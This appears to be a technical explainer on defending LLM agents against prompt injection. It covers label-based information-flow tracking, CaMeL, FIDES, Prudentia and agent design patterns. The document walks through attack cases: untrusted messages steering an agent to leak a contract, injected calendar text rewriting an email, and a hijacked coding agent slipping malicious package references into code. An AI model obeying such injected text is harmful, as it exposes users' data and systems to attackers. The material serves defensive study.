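| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
| The agent reads the contract | Trusted, user and manager | Trusted, user and manager |
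| The agent reads the supplier's message | Untrusted, user, manager and supplier | Untrusted, user and manager |

The harness then applies the policies to whatever the model proposes next:

| Proposed call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the manager a summary | Fails | Passes | Runs |
| Send the supplier the contract | Fails | Fails | Blocked |
| Delete the contract | Fails | Does not apply | Blocked |
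| Send the supplier a delivery date | Fails | Fails | Blocked |

Separate capabilities for reading the contract and emailing the supplier could not prevent the theft attempted in the second call. The labels stop it because they record what the agent has already read.

The user asked for the last call, but the harness blocks it. A model that has read the contract might include part of it in the reply, so the reply has to be labeled as if it does. If the agent had written to the supplier before opening the message, the context would still have been trusted and the email would have gone out, but the agent wouldn't have known which dates the supplier could offer.

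One way to avoid the problem is to keep the supplier's text out of the context of the model that chooses actions. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads the supplier's text.

### CaMeL

CaMeL is the best-known system built on this idea. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It works in five steps:

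1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable but doesn't receive its contents.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
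4. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and updates the tags as values combine. CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's tokens.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a security policy and runs or blocks the call.

For the delivery, the planning model might write a program that fetches the supplier's message, uses the reading model to extract the proposed date, checks that day in the user's calendar, and replies to accept the date or request another. The program never opens the contract, so no injected sentence can cause the agent to send it. The supplier's address comes from the user's contacts and the date comes from the supplier, and the interpreter tracks the two origins separately.

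According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), this gives an agent control-flow integrity, a property that security engineers first defined for ordinary programs. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the reading model, because that model can't call tools.

A fixed plan still allows several kinds of harm. The reading model may return a false value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send the day's schedule to a manager. An injection in a calendar entry can't change the recipient or add another call, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email. The manager has little reason to doubt a false schedule sent from the user's account.

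The policies also have to be right. If a plan sends a file to an address that the agent finds in a message, an attacker can supply his own address without changing the plan. Only a policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop this. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats plain control-flow integrity as CaMeL with no such policies, so an agent can have control-flow integrity and still be open to this attack. Somebody has to write the policies for each tool, and if one mistakenly permits a harmful action, the interpreter will allow it.

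Information can also leak through which branch a program takes. The delivery program sends one of two replies, depending on whether the user is free. Neither reply quotes the calendar, but the supplier can tell from the reply whether the user is free on that date, and could work out much of the calendar by proposing many dates. The user would accept a small leak here as part of arranging a delivery, but in another program the reply might reveal whether a contract's price exceeds a certain sum. A system that tags only copied data would miss such leaks, because the program copies nothing secret into the message.

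Finally, the tags protect values only inside the interpreter. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents a rival design, points out that a value loses its tags once it enters a model's conversation, for instance through a printed result or a summary. It also criticises CaMeL for restricting programs to a subset of Python without user-defined or recursive functions. Its own design has the compiler check a program before it runs, so agents can use the full Scala language.

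Kolluri and colleagues report that agents protected by CaMeL and similar defences complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo. They also object to how earlier papers measured this. Those papers required the protected agent to finish without human help and counted a blocked call as a failure, but let the unprotected agent make the same call as though someone had approved it. Part of the drop therefore comes from making the protected agent work without supervision. The unprotected agent avoids this loss only by accepting the risk of making those calls without approval.

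### What FIDES and the design patterns give up

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which relaxes the separation between planning and reading. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each action after receiving the last result. When a result would lower the context's label, FIDES stores the result in a variable. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a second model extract a value from it in a fixed format, or open it and read everything. If it opens untrusted text, the context becomes untrusted and the policies block consequential actions from then on.

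FIDES can therefore handle tasks that a fixed plan can't, though it can lose permissions partway through a task. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo with its policies on, but practical attacks succeeded with them off, so hiding text in variables isn't a sufficient defence. Under the same policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without the policies, its task completion was 6.3% lower than the basic agent's.

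Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the system instructions and the tool descriptions are all trusted. FIDES's guarantees therefore don't cover an MCP server with a hostile tool description, although a user who connects tools from several suppliers may well encounter one. They also show that this kind of tracking enforces a weaker property than non-interference. The tracking covers data that the agent copies or processes, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choices.

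Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for securing agents with narrower jobs, because they think general-purpose agents built on current models can't offer meaningful security guarantees. In all six patterns, once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The patterns differ in what they prevent the agent from doing.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
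|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | Any response to what an action returned |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changes of plan, and protection of what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Free-text findings and comparisons between the originals |
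| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only through variables | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Steps that nobody could foresee |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the request that the answer should reflect |

A restricted answer can still be false. If a model reads each file and replies only whether it is an invoice, instructions injected into a malicious file can make the model answer yes. But an attacker could get the same result with a fake invoice, so the injection gains him little. A reasonable test for any of the patterns is to ask what an attacker can do by injection that he couldn't do just by supplying bad data.

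### When the content has to choose the next step

A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test doesn't know which file is at fault. The error message points to one file, a comment in that file refers to another, and an issue on the project's website explains why somebody wrote the code that way. The agent is useful because it can change its next step based on any of these. If strangers wrote any of them, a strict system stops the work, either by hiding the text from the planning model or by barring the model from acting on it.

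Costa and colleagues define the difficulty precisely. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if one sequence works for every possible state of the data:

*S*(*d*₁) ∩ *S*(*d*₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

A planner that never looks inside its variables can complete only data-independent tasks, meaning those that need the same sequence of tool calls whatever the data contains. It can forward today's schedule, because the calls don't depend on what is in the calendar, but it can't fix an unknown fault, because different faults need different edits. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a fundamental limitation of these designs: they can't handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

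That paper concerns agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, which raises a second problem. A policy can specify who may receive an email, because "send email" has a definite meaning. It is harder to write a policy about clicks, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Shell commands pose a similar problem, since the text of a command often doesn't determine its effect. To label shell commands safely, a harness would have to treat nearly all of them as consequential.

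Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similarly discouraging result when they apply their patterns to a software engineering agent. Only the dual LLM pattern fits. In the safest version they consider, the agent never reads external code or documentation itself. A second model converts these into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for function names. The conversion would probably remove an injection, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

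This is a strong objection to using strict tracking for a whole coding session, but a weaker one to tracking in general, because many steps don't depend on untrusted content even when the overall task does. For example, an agent makes the same call to run the tests whatever the tests contain. Whether tracking is practical depends on whether the system can let through enough untrusted content for the remaining steps.

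### Letting some content through

A system can release a small piece of untrusted data in a form that leaves little room for instructions. FIDES does this when it restricts the second model's reply to yes or no. If the reply must be one of *m* options, each question gives an attacker at most log₂ *m* bits of influence over the plan. For example, a coding agent could ask which of a project's 500 files an error message refers to, which gives an attacker about nine bits. A hostile message could then send the agent to the wrong file but couldn't tell it to run a command. The method suits searching and sorting, but not writing the fix, which is free text.

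The limits on a release also have to hold as data passes from one software component to the next. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that a gateway approves for a named merchant. A later component looks up the merchant's account number and substitutes the attacker's. The final service receives a valid signature and a permitted operation, but nothing that links the account to the approved merchant. Their system ties each release to the user, the task, the source, the exact value, the tool and an expiry date, and requires separate evidence for every later change to the value.

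In Zheng and Yang's tests, no harmful action ran in 2,560 attacks, while the best of the incomplete configurations let 65.6% through. All 700 ordinary tasks finished automatically, 300 of them with a release of outside data, and the system referred all 200 ambiguous tasks for a decision. Zheng and Yang run a security company and built both the system and the faults it had to catch, and they say the results don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The tests do show that the combined checks can allow a release that somebody has specified in advance, but specifying it is difficult when an agent is looking for an unknown fault.

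An agent can also ask the user to approve data instead of individual actions. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that does this, on top of FIDES. Suppose a colleague's email lists ten jobs. An agent that simply opens the email loses its trusted context and has to request approval for each job. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email. If the user agrees, the label changes to trusted and all ten jobs run without another question. The model also receives the labels and policies, so it can plan around them and avoid opening text it doesn't need.

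To measure the benefit, they count the tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions:

*TCR@k* = (tasks completed with no more than *k* interventions) / (all tasks)

At *k* = 0, Prudentia completed up to 9% more of AgentDojo's tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions across all completed tasks. It needed no interventions on a second benchmark, WASP, but every WASP task is data-independent. Even basic tracking reduced interventions by up to 1.5 times without completing fewer tasks, which suggests that labels can replace many permission prompts.

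These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve each request, so they don't show how well people would judge an email before endorsing it. An endorsement is a larger decision than an ordinary approval because one mistake makes everything in the text trusted. The user may also see different text from what the model receives. The ShadowLeak email contained instructions that a person couldn't see, and a user who endorsed the email would have endorsed them too. A request for endorsement should therefore show the text exactly as the model will receive it. Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for confidential data, because whether a secret may go to someone depends too much on the situation. The user still has to approve each message.

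The third approach gives the untrusted material to a separate agent with few permissions. In the Rule of Two's terms, one session reads untrusted text without access to anything sensitive, and another has that access but never reads the text. For example, a sub-agent could study a bug report inside a sandbox, run the project's tests there, and prepare a fix. Unlike a planner that only handles variables, it can choose its next step based on what it reads, because its mistakes affect only the sandbox.

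The separation lasts only until the sub-agent reports back. If the main agent reads a free-text report, the stranger can influence it through that text, so the report should be labeled untrusted even though another of the user's agents wrote it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends control-flow integrity to groups of agents for this reason, but its experiments use agents without data policies, so the protection covers which tools run and not what information passes through them.

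A coding agent produces changes to a program that will eventually run with someone's full rights. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent doesn't have to install a malicious package or contact an attacker itself. It can add a reference to the package, or put the web request in the program's code, and wait for the developer to run it. An isolated agent can't read the developer's keys while it works, but reviewers should treat its output with the same suspicion as a stranger's pull request. They can compare the finished change with the original task and run it again without credentials, which is easier to do well than approving hundreds of commands as they appear.
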